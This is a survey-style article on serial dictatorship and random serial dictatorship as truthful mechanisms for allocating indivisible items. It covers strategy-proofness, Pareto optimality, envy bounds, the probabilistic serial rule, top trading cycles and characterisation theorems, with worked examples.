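# Serial dictatorship as a truthful mechanism: properties, approximation limits and use in ordinal design

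## The assignment problem, the rule and how it is judged

Serial dictatorship is a rule for allocating indivisible items without money. Agents choose one at a time in some order, each taking her favourite among the remaining items. Institutions use it to assign student rooms, offices and parking spaces, often with a lottery to settle the order. It needs only a ranking from each agent, and no agent can do better by submitting a false one. It does not guarantee a high total value, because an early agent who barely cares which of two items she gets may take the one that a later agent badly wants.

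### The problem

*The Efficient Allocation of Individuals to Positions* (Hylland and Zeckhauser, 1979) sets out the problem that the rule addresses. Legislators need committee seats and students need dormitory rooms, and nobody may pay for the better ones. Hylland and Zeckhauser took the ban on money as given and set aside the question of whether well-off students should be able to buy their way into the good dormitories.

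In the standard version there are $n$ agents and $n$ items, each agent receives exactly one item, and each has a strict ranking of all the items, with no ties. Sönmez and Ünver (2011), in *Matching, Allocation, and Exchange of Discrete Resources*, call this the house allocation problem. Computer scientists tend to call it one-sided matching, because only one side has preferences, as when students are assigned to rooms. The model also assumes that an agent cares only about her own item. This excludes a student who mainly wants to live near her friends, though Hylland and Zeckhauser point out that a small group of friends can often enter as a single unit.

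### The rule, with an example

For a given order of the agents, the rule runs as follows.

1. The first agent receives the item at the top of her ranking.
2. The second agent receives the item she ranks highest among those that remain.
3. Each later agent does the same in her turn, until everyone has an item.

The agents need not be present, since a housing office can collect their rankings beforehand and choose for them. The numbers of agents and items can also differ. If there are too few items, the last agents in the order receive none.

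Random serial dictatorship, also called random priority, is the same rule with the order drawn uniformly at random. Ben Zaquen and Holzman (2026), in *The Domain of RSD Characterization by Efficiency, Symmetry, and Strategy-Proofness*, write it as an average over all $n!$ orders:

$$\mathrm{RSD}(\mathbf{P}) = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\sigma} \mathrm{SD}_{\sigma}(\mathbf{P})$$

Here $\mathbf{P}$ is the list of everyone's rankings, $\sigma$ is an order, and $\mathrm{SD}_{\sigma}(\mathbf{P})$ is the assignment that $\sigma$ produces. The sum represents a lottery in which each order has probability $1/n!$.

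Take three agents and three items, and suppose that each agent privately attaches these values to the items:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Agent 2 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Agent 3 | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.08 |

Agents 1 and 2 both rank a first, b second and c third. Agent 3 ranks b first, then a, then c. If the order is 1-2-3, agent 1 takes a, agent 2 has to settle for b, and agent 3 gets c. The total value is 0.35 + 0.06 + 0.08 = 0.49. The six possible orders give:

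| Order | Agent 1 gets | Agent 2 gets | Agent 3 gets | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-2-3 | a | b | c | 0.49 |
| 1-3-2 | a | c | b | 1.19 |
| 2-1-3 | b | a | c | 1.31 |
| 2-3-1 | c | a | b | 2.02 |
| 3-1-2 | a | c | b | 1.19 |
| 3-2-1 | c | a | b | 2.02 |

The best possible total is 2.02, which the orders 2-3-1 and 3-2-1 reach. The expected total under random serial dictatorship is 1.37, the average over the six orders. Ignoring the reports and choosing an assignment uniformly at random would yield 1.00 on average.

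All four assignments in the table are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other assignment makes someone better off and no one worse off. The two assignments missing from the table both give a to agent 3, who would prefer to swap it for b, and the agent holding b would also prefer to swap. Pareto optimality is a weak guide to total value, though, since one of the missing assignments has a total value of 0.50, slightly more than the Pareto optimal assignment produced by the order 1-2-3.

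Filos-Ratsikas, Frederiksen and Zhang (2014), in *Social welfare in one-sided matchings*, prove that for any values, some order leads to the assignment with the highest total value. The rankings alone are not enough to identify that order.

### Where the rule and its name come from

The rule seems to have no known inventor; Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues call the random version folklore. Hylland and Zeckhauser described the fixed-order version in a footnote without naming it, giving the example of employees bidding for positions by strict seniority. They thought most people would find it inequitable and did not pursue it. Another of their footnotes covers the lottery version.

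For serial dictatorships, Sönmez and Ünver cite Satterthwaite and Sonnenschein's *Strategy-proof Allocation Mechanisms at Differentiable Points* (1981) and a 1994 paper by the economist Lars-Gunnar Svensson, but they credit neither with coining the term. By 1999, Svensson was using "serially dictatorial" for rules that assign indivisible goods to individuals, the problem described above.

### Truthfulness and the other properties

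A rule is truthful, or "strategy-proof" in economists' terms, if no agent can do better by misreporting, whatever the others report. Harvard College's housing assignment shows what can happen without this property. According to Hylland and Zeckhauser, the college assigned freshmen to upperclass houses in 1975 and 1976 by a procedure that used their rankings, and rather few students got their first choice. In 1977 the college switched to a rule that filled first choices in lottery order, skipped anyone whose first choice was already full, and only then considered second choices. A student whose favourite house was popular now had a reason to list her second choice first, and Harvard administrators believed that many students did so. Serial dictatorship removes this incentive, because an agent's report does not affect which items remain when her turn comes.

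Truthfulness has two definitions for a rule that uses a lottery. A rule is truthful in expectation if honesty maximises an agent's expected value, though not necessarily her value after every draw. It is universally truthful if it is a lottery over deterministic truthful rules, so that honesty is best even for an agent who knows the draw. The two can differ even with one agent and two items. Suppose a rule gives her the item she reports as her favourite with probability 2/3 and the other item with probability 1/3. Honesty gets her the item she prefers with probability 2/3 and a lie gets it with probability 1/3, so the rule is truthful in expectation. But if she knew that the draw would give her the item she did not name, she would lie. Random serial dictatorship is universally truthful because it is truthful under each order of the agents.

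Expected value cannot be calculated from rankings alone, because a ranking does not fix the numerical values behind it. Ben Zaquen and Holzman therefore use a stricter test for rules that use only rankings. For every item, an agent's chance of receiving that item or a better one must be at least as high after an honest report as after any lie. Honesty then maximises her expected value, whatever numbers lie behind her ranking.

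Three further properties recur in the theory.

- A rule is anonymous if renaming the agents only renames the outcome. A fixed order fails this, since somebody always goes first. The random order satisfies it, and in the example agents 1 and 2, whose rankings coincide, face the same lottery: a with probability 1/2, b with probability 1/6 and c with probability 1/3.
- A rule is neutral if renaming the items only renames the outcome. Serial dictatorship is neutral with or without the lottery.
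- A rule is nonbossy if an agent cannot change what others get without changing what she gets.

Thomson (2014), in *Non-bossiness*, traces the nonbossy condition to Satterthwaite and Sonnenschein, and argues that it is mainly useful as a technical condition that makes families of rules easier to describe. For an example of a bossy rule, suppose agent 1 chooses first, and agent 2 goes before agent 3 only if agent 1 ranks item b above item c. Agent 1 always gets her favourite item, so she has no reason to lie, but she can decide which of the other two chooses next by reordering items she will never receive. She cannot do this under serial dictatorship with a fixed order.

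### Why designers ask only for rankings

An ordinal mechanism, such as serial dictatorship, takes only rankings as input. A cardinal mechanism also uses numerical values. In the example, those values carry most of the information about who ought to get what, so a designer needs a reason to do without them.

One reason is that people find the numbers hard to supply. Agent 1's values mean that she is indifferent between getting b for certain and a gamble that gives her a with probability 1/3 and c otherwise. For agent 2, the equivalent gamble gives a with probability only 1/43. In *Ordinal Efficiency and Dominated Sets of Assignments*, Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez consider it unrealistic in most applications to expect agents to reveal preferences over lotteries, and see this as a major reason why the random-order rule is popular.

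The other reason is that agents can gain by exaggerating numerical values. Suppose a designer collects values and picks the assignment with the highest reported total. With honest reports, agent 1 gets c. If she claims values of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01, she gets a. She gains 0.03, and the true total falls from 2.02 to 1.19. Some truthful rules use numbers, and Hylland and Zeckhauser proposed a simulated market in which people in effect buy shares of probability in each position. However, their claim that people will report honestly in this market depends on there being many people relative to the capacity of each position.

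A mechanism that uses only rankings can lose value. Suppose agents 1 and 2 exchange their values. Both still rank a, b, c, so any ordinal mechanism must return the same lottery as before, but the best assignment now gives a to agent 1 and c to agent 2. To do well in both cases, a designer can at best give b to agent 3 and toss a coin for a between the other two. This gives an expected total value of 1.605 in either case, against 2.02 for someone who knows the values.

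Here the coin toss lowers total value by harming one agent more than it helps another. Hylland and Zeckhauser give an example in which a random order is worse for everybody than another lottery. Two people value jobs A, B and C at 100, 10 and 0, and a third values them at 100, 80 and 0. Their rankings are identical, so under a random order each person gets each job with probability 1/3, and the expected values are 36⅔, 36⅔ and 60. Giving B to the third person and tossing a coin for A between the first two raises these to 50, 50 and 80. No one can tell from the rankings alone which of the three should get B.

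Some losses of this kind can be avoided using the rankings alone, without knowing the agents' numerical values. Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez discuss an example from the economists Anna Bogomolnaia and Hervé Moulin. Agents 1 and 2 rank four items a, b, c, d, and agents 3 and 4 rank them b, a, d, c. Under the random order, each agent gets her first choice with probability 5/12, her second with 1/12, her third with 5/12 and her last with 1/12. Another lottery gives each agent her first choice with probability 1/2 and her third with probability 1/2. Every agent prefers this lottery, whatever her values.

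Bogomolnaia and Moulin's probabilistic serial rule produces that better lottery. Agents "eat" shares of their favourite available items at equal speed, and the shares become lottery probabilities. Agents 1 and 2 start on a while agents 3 and 4 start on b, and both items run out at the halfway point. Agents 1 and 2 then move on to c, and agents 3 and 4 to d. However, the rule is not truthful; Ben Zaquen and Holzman note that it meets only a weaker version of truthfulness.

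### Three ways to measure welfare

Measuring how much a rule loses requires adding up different people's gains, which rankings alone don't allow. Researchers therefore assume that hidden numerical values underlie the rankings, run the rule on the rankings alone, and compare the result with the best assignment for those values. The approximation factor, also called distortion for ordinal rules, is the worst-case ratio of the optimum to the rule's result, so it is at least 1. In the example, the ratio for the random order is 2.02/1.37, or about 1.47, but the factor could be higher because the example covers only one set of values. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues use the inverse ratio, so their figures are below 1 and need inverting. The literature makes three different assumptions about the hidden values.

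**Values on a common scale.** Multiplying all of an agent's values by a positive number or adding a constant to them gives equivalent values, so without a convention one agent could count a million times as much as another. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues observe that no truthful rule can guarantee anything worthwhile without such a convention. The unit-sum convention makes each agent's values add up to 1, as in the example. The unit-range convention sets the value of her best item to 1 and that of her worst to 0.

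The choice of scale matters because agent 1's near-indifference disappears on the unit-range scale. Her values become 1, 1/3 and 0, and giving a to her is exactly as good as giving it to agent 2, so four of the six orders reach the optimum, up from two. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues defend adding up rescaled values as a goal, but concede that it is arguably less natural than adding up values where money provides the unit.

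**Distances as costs to minimise.** Suppose that agents and items are points in a space and that an agent's cost for an item is her distance from it. Families may want a nearby school, and reviewers may want papers close to their expertise. Charikar, Haqi and colleagues (2026), in *Sublinear Metric Distortion for Matching*, study this setting, in which the aim is a small total distance and the rule has only each agent's ranking of the items from nearest to farthest. The distances must form a metric: going directly is never longer than going through a third point. For agents $i$ and $j$ and items $a$ and $b$ this implies

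$$d(i,a) \le d(i,b) + d(j,b) + d(j,a),$$

so if both agents are near b and agent $j$ is near a, agent $i$ cannot be far from a. Nobody needs to rescale anything, because every distance is in the same unit.

**Distances as values to maximise.** When larger distances are better, the problem is usually to pair agents with one another, as when a teacher pairs pupils who are unlike each other. Under serial dictatorship, the agent whose turn it is takes the partner she ranks highest among those available, and both leave. Random matching now draws the pairs uniformly at random. Greedy matching repeatedly pairs two agents who rank each other highest among those left. Such a pair always exists, because the two remaining agents who are farthest apart are each other's first choice.

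The guarantees for serial dictatorship differ greatly between the three measures, seemingly because a bad assignment affects the total differently under each. When distances are costs, the optimum may be close to zero, so sending a single agent to a faraway item can multiply the total many times over. When distances are values, a poor choice of partner seldom destroys much of the total, because the triangle inequality ensures that if two agents are far apart, any third agent is at least half that distance from one of them. Values on a common scale obey no such condition linking one agent's values to another's, but the scale limits how much any one agent can lose.

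## What is proved for every set of preferences: truthfulness, efficiency and fairness

### Why no agent gains by lying

Under any fixed order, an agent's turn comes at the same point whatever she reports, and the items left by then depend only on the choices of the agents before her. Her report therefore affects her own result only by determining which of those items she receives, and an honest ranking gets her the one she likes best. This holds whether the other agents are honest, mistaken or lying.

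In a sequential dictatorship, the items that earlier agents take can determine who chooses next, so the designer doesn't have to settle the whole order in advance. *Incentives and Efficiency in Constrained Allocation Mechanisms* (2020) shows that such rules stay truthful and Pareto optimal under any constraint on which combinations of items the designer may hand out. Each agent picks her favourite among the items compatible with the earlier choices.

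Truthfulness depends on each agent choosing only once. Suppose agents 1 and 2 take turns picking from four items until each has two. Agent 1 goes first and ranks them a, b, c, d, while agent 2 ranks them b, c, d, a. If agent 1 starts with a, agent 2 takes b and agent 1 ends up with a and c. If she starts with b instead, agent 2 takes c and agent 1 can still take a on her second turn, so she gets her two favorite items.

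### Lies by groups, and honesty under a random order

Serial dictatorship also resists lies by groups, since any group lie that changes the assignment harms at least one of the liars. Suppose a group's false reports change the assignment. The first agent in the order whose item changes chooses from the same items as she would if everyone were honest, because everyone before her gets the same item either way. An honest report would therefore give her the same item, so she must be one of the liars, and she has swapped her favourite available item for a worse one.

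Economists call this property "group strategy-proofness", and it is stronger than truthfulness. Under the bossy rule described earlier, no single agent can gain by lying, but agent 2 can ask agent 1 to let her choose before agent 3, and agent 1 loses nothing by agreeing.

Random serial dictatorship is universally truthful even if the draw is not uniform. For example, the lottery can favour senior employees, provided that the reports don't influence it.

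Serial dictatorship with a random order also meets the stricter truthfulness condition for rules that use only rankings. For every $k$, honesty gives an agent at least as high a chance of getting one of her $k$ favourite items as lying would. This holds because, in every draw of the order, honesty gets her an item at least as good as a lie would.

### When honesty is obviously best

A rule can be truthful without its participants being able to see why. Li (2015), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, proposed a stricter standard to separate rules whose incentives are easy to recognise from those that require careful reasoning. A strategy is obviously dominant if it passes the following test against every alternative. Consider any point at which the two strategies first call for different actions. The best result that could follow from the alternative must be no better than the worst result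 that could follow from the strategy:

$$\max\, u(\text{alternative}) \;\le\; \min\, u(\text{strategy}).$$

Here $u$ is the agent's value for her result. The maximum and the minimum range over everything the other agents might do and everything the agent does not know (Bade and Gonczarowski, 2016, *Gibbard-Satterthwaite Success Stories and Obvious Strategyproofness*). A rule is obviously strategy-proof if truthful reporting passes this test for every agent.

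Serial dictatorship is obviously strategyproof if the agents choose in turn. Suppose b, c and d are still available and an agent prefers them in that order. She is certain to get b if she takes it, and can get at best c if she does anything else. Pycia and Troyan (2016) give the general reason in *Obvious Dominance and Random Priority*, which is that each agent moves only once and nothing that happens afterwards can change the set she picks from.

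The same rule fails the test if agents submit their lists in advance. Suppose an agent ranks the items a, b, c, d and may be third in line. If she submits an honest list, she might get c, because earlier agents might take both a and b. If she puts b first, she might get b. The best result of lying is better than the worst result of honesty, so honesty is not obviously dominant.

But the two results come from different situations. For any given choices by the earlier agents, the honest list does at least as well as the false one. An agent can work this out only by comparing the lists case by case, which Li calls contingent reasoning. He proves that the obviously dominant strategies are exactly those that an agent who cannot reason this way can still recognise as dominant. Experiments are needed to measure how often real people recognise them.

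Li also shows that a choice rule has an obviously strategy-proof version exactly when a planner can carry it out using only promises whose breach the affected agent could detect. In the housing example, a student who picks a room from those on display sees that she gets it, whereas a student who hands in a list has to trust the office to process everyone's lists in the right order.

Obvious strategy-proofness also rules out any group lie that makes every liar better off. If such a lie existed, the first member to depart from honesty would get an outcome better than one honesty could have given her, which the definition excludes. Arribillaga, Massó and Neme (2025), in *Group Obvious Strategy-proofness*, strengthen the definition so that honesty must be obviously dominant for groups as well as individuals, and find that exactly the same choice rules satisfy it.

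### Every outcome is Pareto optimal, and every Pareto optimal outcome is possible

A slight adaptation of the argument about group lies proves Pareto optimality. Suppose serial dictatorship produces one assignment and a second assignment makes someone better off and no one worse off. Some agent is the first in the order whose item differs between the two. All the agents before her have the same items in both, so the item she gets in the second assignment was available when she chose. She chose an item she liked more, so the second assignment makes her worse off, which is a contradiction.

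This proof relies on strict rankings. If agent 1 is indifferent between a and b and takes a, while agent 2 wants only a, a swap would help agent 2 without hurting agent 1. A designer who allows ties needs a careful way to break them.

The converse also holds: some order produces any given Pareto optimal assignment. The proof has two steps.

1. At least one agent holds her favourite item. Suppose nobody does, and let each agent point to whoever holds her favourite. Following the pointers must eventually lead back to an agent already visited, which gives a cycle. If everyone in the cycle takes the item she is pointing at, they all gain and nobody else loses, so the assignment was not Pareto optimal.
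2. Put an agent who holds her favourite item first in the order, and remove her and her item. The assignment of the remaining items must still be Pareto optimal, since any improvement among the remaining agents would have been an improvement in the full problem. Repeat the first step until nobody remains.

The same cycle argument underlies the result of Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues that some order reaches the highest total value. An assignment with that total must be Pareto optimal, because making one agent better off without making another worse off would raise the total. In the earlier three-agent example, the best assignment gives agents 2 and 3 their favourites, so they can choose first, in either order, and agent 1 chooses last.

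The random order therefore produces the best assignment with positive probability, but that probability can be tiny. When all $n$ agents have the same ranking, each of the $n!$ orders produces a different assignment. If only one of these has the highest total value, the random order produces it with probability $1/n!$, which for ten agents is less than one in three million.

### Equal treatment, and how much envy remains

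Because the random order is anonymous, it treats equals equally: two agents who submit the same ranking face the same lottery.

A stronger condition is envy-freeness, which here means that no agent's expected value for another agent's lottery exceeds her expected value for her own. Random serial dictatorship need not satisfy it, even though agent A cannot gain by copying agent B's report. Copying the report does not get A the lottery B now has. It gets her the lottery that both would face if they competed for the same items in the same order of preference, so she may still prefer B's current lottery to her own. Connor, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Random Serial Dictatorship is √2-Envy-Free*, found the mistaken claim that the rule is envy-free in Wikipedia's article on it as it stood in early 2023 and in an answer from ChatGPT.

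Their simplest counterexample has three agents. A ranks the items a > b > c, B ranks them b > a > c, and C ranks them a > c > b. A values a at 1, b at slightly less than 1 and c at 0. Over the six orders, A gets a three times, b once and c twice, while B gets b five times and c once. A therefore gets an item worth about 1 to her in four orders, and B gets such an item in five. As A's value for b approaches 1, her expected value for B's lottery approaches 5/4 of her expected value for her own.

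The proof that this ratio never exceeds 2 pairs each order in which A comes before B with the order in which they trade places. In the first order, A likes her own item at least as much as B's. In the second, B picks from the same set that A faced in the first, so A likes B's new item no more than the item she got in the first order. A's total value for B's two items is therefore at most twice her value for that item.

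Connor and colleagues lower the bound to √2, about 1.414, by also tracking the other agents. Fix the other agents' order, and let one of A and B choose after $i$ of them and the other after $j$ of them, with $i \le j$. Let $x_i$ and $y_i$ be A's values for her favourite and second favourite among the items left after $i$ of the others have chosen, in a run without A and B. Either A or B can take the earlier place, which gives two orders to compare. If B takes A's favourite when choosing earlier, then over the two orders combined A values her own items at least as much as B's.

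Net envy can arise only if B takes something else at the earlier place. Over the two orders, A then receives at least $x_i + y_j$ and values B's items at no more than $x_j + y_i$. The difference is at most

$$(x_j - y_j) - (x_i - y_i).$$

So A can envy B on balance only if the gap between her best and second-best available items widens as the others choose. Adding up over all positions gives an upper bound on the envy ratio, and a convexity argument shows that this bound is largest when each item is worth either 1 or 0 to A. If A's second favourite stays valuable for a share $p$ of the time that her favourite does, the ratio is at most

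$$1 + \frac{2p(1-p)}{1+p^2}.$$

This expression reaches its maximum of √2 when $p = \sqrt{2} - 1$, or about 0.414.

No smaller bound is possible, because Feldman and colleagues had already found a sequence of instances that approaches √2, which Connor and colleagues simplify. There are many agents besides A and B. There is one item b, there are enough interchangeable a items for a share $p$ of the other agents, and the remaining items are c items. The other agents want an a item first and a c item second. B wants b first, and A slightly prefers an a item to b and values c items at 0.

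With many agents, each agent's turn is in effect a random time between 0 and 1, and the a items run out at about time $p$. A gets a valuable item if her turn comes before $p$. If she and B both come after $p$ and she comes first, she takes b. Her expected value is therefore $p + (1-p)^2/2$, or $(1+p^2)/2$. B gets b unless A has taken it, so A's expected value for B's lottery is $(1+2p-p^2)/2$. At $p = 0.414$ these values are about 0.586 and 0.828, a ratio of √2.

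The √2 bound holds for any non-negative values, as long as each agent values at least one item above zero. It also holds when the numbers of agents and items differ, if each agent wants only one item. When each agent receives several items over successive rounds and adds up their values, the bound is still √2 if each round uses a new random order, but it rises to between 1.5 and about 1.707 if every round uses the same random order.

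A truthful rule cannot remove the remaining envy without giving up a good deal of efficiency. Shende and Purohit (2020), in *Strategy-proof and Envy-free Mechanisms for House Allocation*, prove that with three or more agents, no truthful and envy-free rule can guarantee even that everyone gets her favourite item when all the favourites are different. Random matching, which ignores the reports, is truthful and envy-free but fails this modest test of efficiency.

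### Inefficiency before the draw

The four-agent example that showed how the random order can waste probability comes from Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2001), in *A new solution to the random assignment problem*. Agents 1 and 2 rank the items a, b, c, d, and agents 3 and 4 rank them b, a, d, c. Agent 1 is equally likely to have each of the four places in the order, and her probabilities follow from going through them:

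- If she goes first, she takes a.
- If she goes second, she finds a gone when agent 2 went first, which has probability 1/3, and takes b. Otherwise she takes a.
- If she goes third, a and b are always gone, and she takes c.
- If she goes last, she gets d when agent 2 went third, which has probability 1/3. Otherwise she gets c.

Her chance of a is 1/4 + 1/4 × 2/3 = 5/12, and her chance of b is 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12. The same calculation gives her c with probability 5/12 and d with probability 1/12. Agents 3 and 4 have the same probabilities, but with a and b swapped and c and d swapped.

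Agent 1 thus has a 1/12 chance of b but prefers a, and agent 3 has a 1/12 chance of a but prefers b. Both would gain by swapping these chances and by making the same kind of swap with c and d. Once agents 2 and 4 do the same, everyone has the better lottery described earlier, with equal chances of her first and third choices. Each agent gains 1/12 of the difference in value between her two best items plus 1/12 of the difference between her two worst, so the gain can be small.

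Each order still produces a Pareto optimal outcome. Agent 1 gets b only when agent 2 has a, so swapping a and b would never help them both. The waste appears only when the outcomes are averaged over the orders. Bogomolnaia and Moulin therefore defined a stronger condition, ordinal efficiency. A lottery is ordinally efficient if no other lottery gives every agent at least as high a chance of getting one of her $k$ favourites, for every $k$, and gives some agent a strictly higher chance for some $k$.

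The four agents could reach the better lottery by lying together, with agents 1 and 2 reporting a, c, b, d and agents 3 and 4 reporting b, d, a, c. This doesn't contradict the earlier result on group lies, which applies to each order separately. Under the order 1-2-3-4, for example, agent 2 gets c by keeping to the pact but would have got b by reporting honestly. Each agent also has a reason to break the pact, since honesty remains her best report whatever the others do.

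Bogomolnaia and Moulin proved that with four or more agents, no rule is truthful and ordinally efficient and also treats equals equally. Any two of these properties are compatible. For example, serial dictatorship with a fixed order is truthful and ordinally efficient, and random serial dictatorship is truthful and treats equals equally. The conflict remains when agents report numerical values. Shende and Purohit cite a 1990 theorem by Lin Zhou that no truthful rule can both treat equals equally and guarantee that no other lottery raises one agent's expected value without lowering another's. They also cite work on large regular markets, where the conflict disappears.

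### The probabilistic serial rule

The probabilistic serial rule satisfies ordinal efficiency and equal treatment but not truthfulness. If each item counts as one unit of food and agents eat from time 0 to time 1, each agent eats exactly one unit in total. The designer then draws an assignment from a lottery that matches the agents' shares, which always exists by the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem.

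In the three-agent example of envy, A and C start on a while B starts on b. Item a runs out at time 1/2. A then joins B on b, and C moves to c. Item b runs out at time 3/4, and all three finish on c. The table compares the result with that of the random order.

| Agent | Ranking | Random serial dictatorship | Probabilistic serial rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | a, b, c | a 1/2, b 1/6, c 1/3 | a 1/2, b 1/4, c 1/4 |
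| B | b, a, c | b 5/6, c 1/6 | b 3/4, c 1/4 |
| C | a, c, b | a 1/2, c 1/2 | a 1/2, c 1/2 |

A no longer envies B, because each now has a 3/4 chance of getting a or b, and A's share includes the item she likes best. In general, no agent envies another. As long as any of an agent's $k$ favourites remain, she is eating one of them, so nobody can eat more of those items than she does.

Ordinal efficiency follows from the order in which the items run out. If an agent has eaten some of b but prefers a, then a ran out before b. A cycle of trades that benefited everyone in it would require each item to run out before the next one in the cycle, which is impossible.

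The example also shows that an agent can gain by lying. Suppose B reports a, b, c instead of b, a, c. All three agents start on a, which runs out at time 1/3, and A and B then share b equally. B ends up with a 1/3 chance of a, a 1/2 chance of b and a 1/6 chance of c. If she values b at 1 and c at 0, the lie raises her expected value whenever she values a at more than 3/4. When she values a at nearly 1, her expected value rises from 3/4 to nearly 5/6. The lie works because only A competes with her for b, and only after a runs out, so she can take a share of a first and still get half of b.

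The rule as described requires strict rankings. *A solution to the random assignment problem over the complete domain* (Katta and Sethuraman, 2004) extends it to agents who are indifferent between some items.

A designer can also compromise by using a truthful rule with some probability and a better-performing, manipulable one otherwise. Mennle and Seuken (2015), in *The Pareto Frontier for Random Mechanisms*, prove that such a mixture is at least as good as the weighted average of its parts, both in how much an agent can gain by lying and in how far the rule falls short of its goal. The first small concession on truthfulness therefore brings the largest improvement in performance. Their examples are voting rules, but the theorems also cover assignment problems. Mennle and Seuken measure the gain from lying with each agent's values scaled between 0 and 1.

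### Equivalence with trading from random endowments

Another way to allocate the items is to hand them out at random and let the agents trade through a procedure called top trading cycles. Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez (1998), in *Random Serial Dictatorship and the Core from Random Endowments*, proved that this produces the same lottery as random serial dictatorship. Carroll (2013) describes the procedure in *A General Equivalence Theorem for Allocation of Indivisible Objects*. Each agent points to the owner of her favourite remaining item, possibly herself. At least one cycle forms, and everyone in a cycle receives the item she chose and leaves. This repeats until nobody is left.

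In the earlier example, agents 1 and 2 rank a, b, c, and agent 3 ranks b, a, c. Suppose the initial draw gives b to agent 1, c to agent 2 and a to agent 3. Agents 1 and 3 point to each other and swap, and agent 2 keeps c. The six possible draws give the following results.

| Final assignment (agents 1, 2, 3) | Initial draws leading to it | Orders leading to it |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 1 | 1 |
| a, c, b | 2 | 2 |
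| b, a, c | 1 | 1 |
| c, a, b | 2 | 2 |

Carroll's proof matches each initial draw with an order that produces the same assignment. The order lists the agents by the round in which they leave the trading procedure. Serial dictatorship in that order gives the same assignment because each agent gets her favourite among the items that remain at the start of her round, and no two agents in the same round want the same item. The hard part is arranging the agents within each round so that every order corresponds to exactly one draw. Carroll shows that this is possible because the numbers of draws and orders to be matched are always equal.

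Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez argued that the equivalence supports the wide use of the random order, as the economist Mihai Manea notes. The equivalence also implies that, under random serial dictatorship, each agent gets one of her $k$ favourite items with probability at least $k/n$ for every $k$, because a random endowment gives her one of them with probability $k/n$ and trading never leaves her worse off. No agent would therefore prefer random matching.

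Carroll's version of the theorem covers many other trading schemes in which each item has a priority order over the agents. One application, by Parag Pathak and Jay Sethuraman, came from the secondary round of New York City's high school match. If students trade priorities through top trading cycles, each student's chances are the same whether the priorities come from a single citywide lottery or a separate lottery for each school.

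Two procedures that produce the same lottery can differ in how easy they are to understand. Li proves that with three or more agents, no version of top trading cycles is obviously strategy-proof. The first agent to face a real choice may name her favourite item and end up keeping her own item, whereas naming her second favourite might have got her that one. Pycia and Troyan show that random priority is the only rule that is efficient, fair and simple to play, in senses they define precisely.

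### The missing measure of total value

These proofs hold for any values consistent with the rankings, so they guarantee little about total value. In the first three-agent example, each agent does best by reporting truthfully and the outcome is Pareto optimal under all six orders, yet the total value ranges from 0.49 to 2.02.

The $k/n$ guarantee implies a crude bound. Each agent's expected value is at least the average of her values for the $n$ items, so if each agent's values add up to 1, the expected total is at least 1. The optimum is at most $n$, so the random order loses at most a factor of $n$. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues show that the worst-case factor grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$, but their proof has to use the hidden values as well as the rankings.

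## Uniqueness theorems: which other truthful rules exist

A characterisation theorem identifies every rule that meets a given set of conditions. If serial dictatorship is the only such rule, a designer who wants a higher total value has to give up a condition. If other rules also qualify, she can look among them for one that does better.

### Svensson's theorem for fixed orders

Svensson proved in 1999 that serial dictatorships with a fixed order are the only deterministic rules that are truthful, nonbossy and neutral. These three conditions imply Pareto optimality, so the theorem does not need to assume it.

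1. Suppose an agent gets item x and then submits a new ranking in which no item has newly risen above x. She still gets x. If she got another item y, she would have to rank y above x in the new ranking, since otherwise she could gain by going back to the old one. But then y was above x in the old ranking too, and she could have gained by switching to the new one. Because the rule is nonbossy, everyone else also keeps the same item.
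2. Let all agents submit the same ranking. Call the agent who gets the top item agent 1, the agent who gets the next item agent 2, and so on. By neutrality, this order is the same for every common ranking, whatever the items are called.
3. Now take any set of rankings, and let $s_1, \dots, s_n$ be the items that agents 1 to $n$ would take if they chose in that order. If everyone submitted the ranking $s_1 > s_2 > \dots > s_n$, the rule would give $s_i$ to agent $i$. Switch the agents to their real rankings one at a time. The only items that agent $i$ really prefers to $s_i$ are ones that earlier agents took, and those were already above $s_i$ in the common ranking. By the first step, nobody's item changes.

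The theorem fails if any of its conditions is dropped. A rule that gives each agent in turn her least favourite remaining item is neutral and nonbossy but not truthful. In another rule, agents 1 and 2 choose first and second, and agent 3 chooses before agent 4 only if agents 1 and 2 submitted identical rankings. This rule is truthful, neutral and Pareto optimal, but it is bossy and so is not a serial dictatorship.

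### Several items per agent

The theorem extends to agents who each receive several items. A quota rule fixes the order of the agents and how many items each one gets, and each agent takes her favourite remaining items in a single turn. Szilvia Pápai proved a version for agents who always prefer more items to fewer, with Pareto optimality among its conditions. Moshe Babaioff and Noam Manaker Morag later showed that every truthful, nonbossy and neutral rule is a quota rule, including when an agent's value for a set of items is the sum of their individual values.

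The proof is easiest to follow for agents who compare two bundles by the best item that is in only one of them. When the agents submit the same ranking, neutrality again fixes which positions in it each agent gets. Agent 1 could now get the first and third positions and agent 2 the second, as if they were taking turns. Suppose both rank a, b, c, so that agent 1 gets a and c. If agent 2 submits b, c, a instead, the allocation stays the same because her item, b, has only moved up. But if agent 1 then submits b, c, a as well, she gets the first and third items on that list, b and a. She prefers these to a and c, so the rule is not truthful. Quota rules avoid this problem by giving each agent consecutive positions.

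If Pareto optimality is not required, the quotas need not cover all the items. With four items and quotas of one and two, one item stays unassigned. Even when the quotas cover every item, both agents can sometimes gain by trading. Suppose agent 1 values items a, b, c and d at 5, 4, 3 and 2, and agent 2 values them at 3, 10, 2 and 1. With quotas of two each, agent 1 takes a and b, which she values at 9, and agent 2 gets c and d, which she values at 3. If agent 1 traded b for c and d, each agent would value her own bundle at 10.

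### Without neutrality: ownership and inheritance

A designer who gives up neutrality can give different agents first claim to different items. Top trading cycles with fixed initial owners does this and is still truthful, nonbossy and Pareto optimal. If agent 1 owns a and agent 2 owns b, agent 1 gets a when both rank a first, and agent 2 gets b when both rank b first, so no single order of agents describes the rule.

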